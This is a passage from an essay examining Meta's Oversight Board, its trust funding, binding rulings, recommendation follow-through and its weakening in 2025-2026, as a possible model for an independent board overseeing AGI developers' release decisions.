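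The members of Meta's Oversight Board are prominent, but most have relevant experience. The board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* lists Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark; Alan Rusbridger, who edited *The Guardian* for twenty years; the Nobel Peace Prize winner Tawakkol Karman; many law professors; and a former vice president of the European Court of Human Rights. Deciding whether a post is a threat or a political slogan is close to the work of judges and editors, so the members needed much less technical help than a former president would have needed to judge an AI model.

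Meta gave the board more protection than Google gave either of its outside panels:

- **Money.** Meta pays into a separate trust and cannot take the money back. It committed $130 million at first and $150 million more in 2022.
- **Employment.** The members have contracts with a company that the trust set up, and Meta cannot dismiss them. Meta does appoint the trustees.
- **Removal.** Members can lose their seats early only for breaking the code of conduct. The charter forbids the trustees to remove anyone over a ruling, as Facebook (2019) explained when it published the text.
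- **Succession.** Since April 2023 Meta has had no part in choosing new members.

Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), the board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which must carry them out within seven days unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical capacity. The board's recommendations about Meta's general rules are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within sixty days. Meta may refuse a request for information if it considers the request unnecessary, impractical or legally risky.

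Douek (2024) notes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the charter provides no way to enforce even the board's binding rulings, and that the board has power only as long as Meta agrees to it. Meta has so far kept its promise to follow those rulings.

### Why Meta could accept binding rulings

Losing a case does Meta almost no harm. It has to restore or delete one post out of billions, and it can blame the board if people are angry. Meta makes its money from advertising, the algorithms that choose what users see, and the design of its platforms, and the board had no authority over any of these. Douek compares this arrangement to courts under authoritarian governments, where rulers sometimes tolerate independent judges but keep important subjects away from them. She describes Meta's version as "fairly robust independence mechanisms within an extremely limited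 jurisdiction".

Meta needed the board to have some real independence, since a board that always agreed with the company would not have made Meta's decisions look fairer. Noah Feldman, the law professor who proposed the idea to the company, had also hoped the board would resist pressure to censor. Zuckerberg put more emphasis on having decisions made outside the company.

The board can also avoid hard decisions, a weakness that Meta did not design. Its most famous case began in January 2021, when Meta suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol and asked the board to review the decision. The board upheld the suspension in May but told Meta to decide how long it should last. Douek argues that the board has too often avoided the hardest questions in this way, although it was created to answer them. An AGI board with a clear veto might likewise return the most dangerous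 decision to the company for reconsideration.

An AI developer would find this narrow scope hard to copy. A social network makes millions of small decisions, so its owner can hand some of them to a board. An AI company makes only a few decisions about releasing its best model, and each may be worth billions of dollars. A social network can usually correct a mistake about a post within days, but nobody can recall a model once other people have copied it. A developer could still start with smaller matters, such as whether to sell to a particular customer, and let a board build a record before it rules on a release. The trust would need hardly any changes, because it depends on how the owner pays and not on what the board decides.

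### What Meta did with the recommendations

Meta's Oversight Board published more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Users had sent it over a million appeals by the end of 2021. Meta has given it more than $280 million, or roughly $1.4 million per decision, although that money also pays for research and policy advice.

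Its recommendations reach more people than its rulings do, but the success rate depends on what counts as success:

| Counted up to | Recommendations | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 266 | Carried out in full or in part | 28 per cent |
| May 2024 | 266 | The same, plus those on which Meta reported progress | 59 per cent |
| End of 2024 | 317 | Carried out, in progress, or something Meta said it already did | 74 per cent |

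The May 2024 figures come from gadgetblog's *Meta's Oversight Board made just 53 decisions in 2023*, and the last row comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). A year later, the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* stated that Meta had "implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. That probably overstates what Meta did, since the similar figure a year earlier included unfinished work and practices already in place. In an appendix covering the second half of 2025, Meta listed 89 recommendations and marked 21 complete.

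Some of the changes were substantial. The board persuaded Meta to let Iranian protesters post a slogan meaning "down with Khamenei", and posts containing it rose by 29 per cent on the Instagram accounts the board tracked. Meta now tells users which rule it thinks they have broken. It also shortened the long delays in its system of extra reviews, during which some harmful posts by celebrities and politicians had stayed online. Douek objects that counting completed recommendations does not show whether users are better off. The rise in Iranian posts is partial evidence that they are, though more posts are not always an improvement.

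Meta can reject a recommendation from its Oversight Board, but it has to reply publicly within two months, so outsiders can judge its reasons. A board overseeing an AGI developer could use the same rule. The developer would need to keep some replies secret, particularly those about hacking or biological weapons, but it could publish the rest.

### The board in 2026

In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech. He did not consult the board, although Meta had sometimes sought its advice on major changes. Michael McConnell, one of the board's co-chairs, speaking only for himself, said that the decision looked like "buckling to political pressure", according to Fortune (2025). The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", as The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's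 fact-check ending decree* reported. The board could still restore or remove individual posts, but under Meta's new rules.

In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza welcomed Meta's promise to fund the board through 2028. But in April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the board. Meta replied that "nothing has changed" about its commitment, but a source told Engadget that the company had paid only half of the money for 2028.

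The irrevocable trust therefore secured the board's funding only for a time. Meta could not take back what it had already paid in response to an unwelcome ruling, but it could decline to pay again. An endowment large enough to fund the board from its returns would have solved this. Endowing an AGI board that needs a few experts and lawyers would cost an AI company very little compared with training a model.

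The board had 20 members in July 2026, half the number originally planned (Oversight Board, 2026), and it continued to criticise Meta. In September it called Meta's protections against deepfakes inadequate (MediaPost, *Meta Deepfake Protections Are 'Inadequate,' Oversight Board Says*, 2026). In October it condemned the removal of posts about Brazil's election and the "No Kings" protests against Trump, which Meta blamed on technical faults (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026). It had also started to review Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts, which modestly expanded its authority. Writing on Meta's behalf in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) presented these reviews as a way to make such decisions more transparent.

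Some members would like to oversee AI companies too. Suzanne Nossel, a former head of the writers' organisation PEN America, analysed the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude and argued that the model needed the kind of oversight her board gives Meta. Some AI companies had privately said they were open to working with the board, according to Engadget's source. But Meta would have to approve changes to the board's governing documents, and by April it had not agreed. The members, who had spent five years learning confidential details of Meta's systems, would be advising its competitors.
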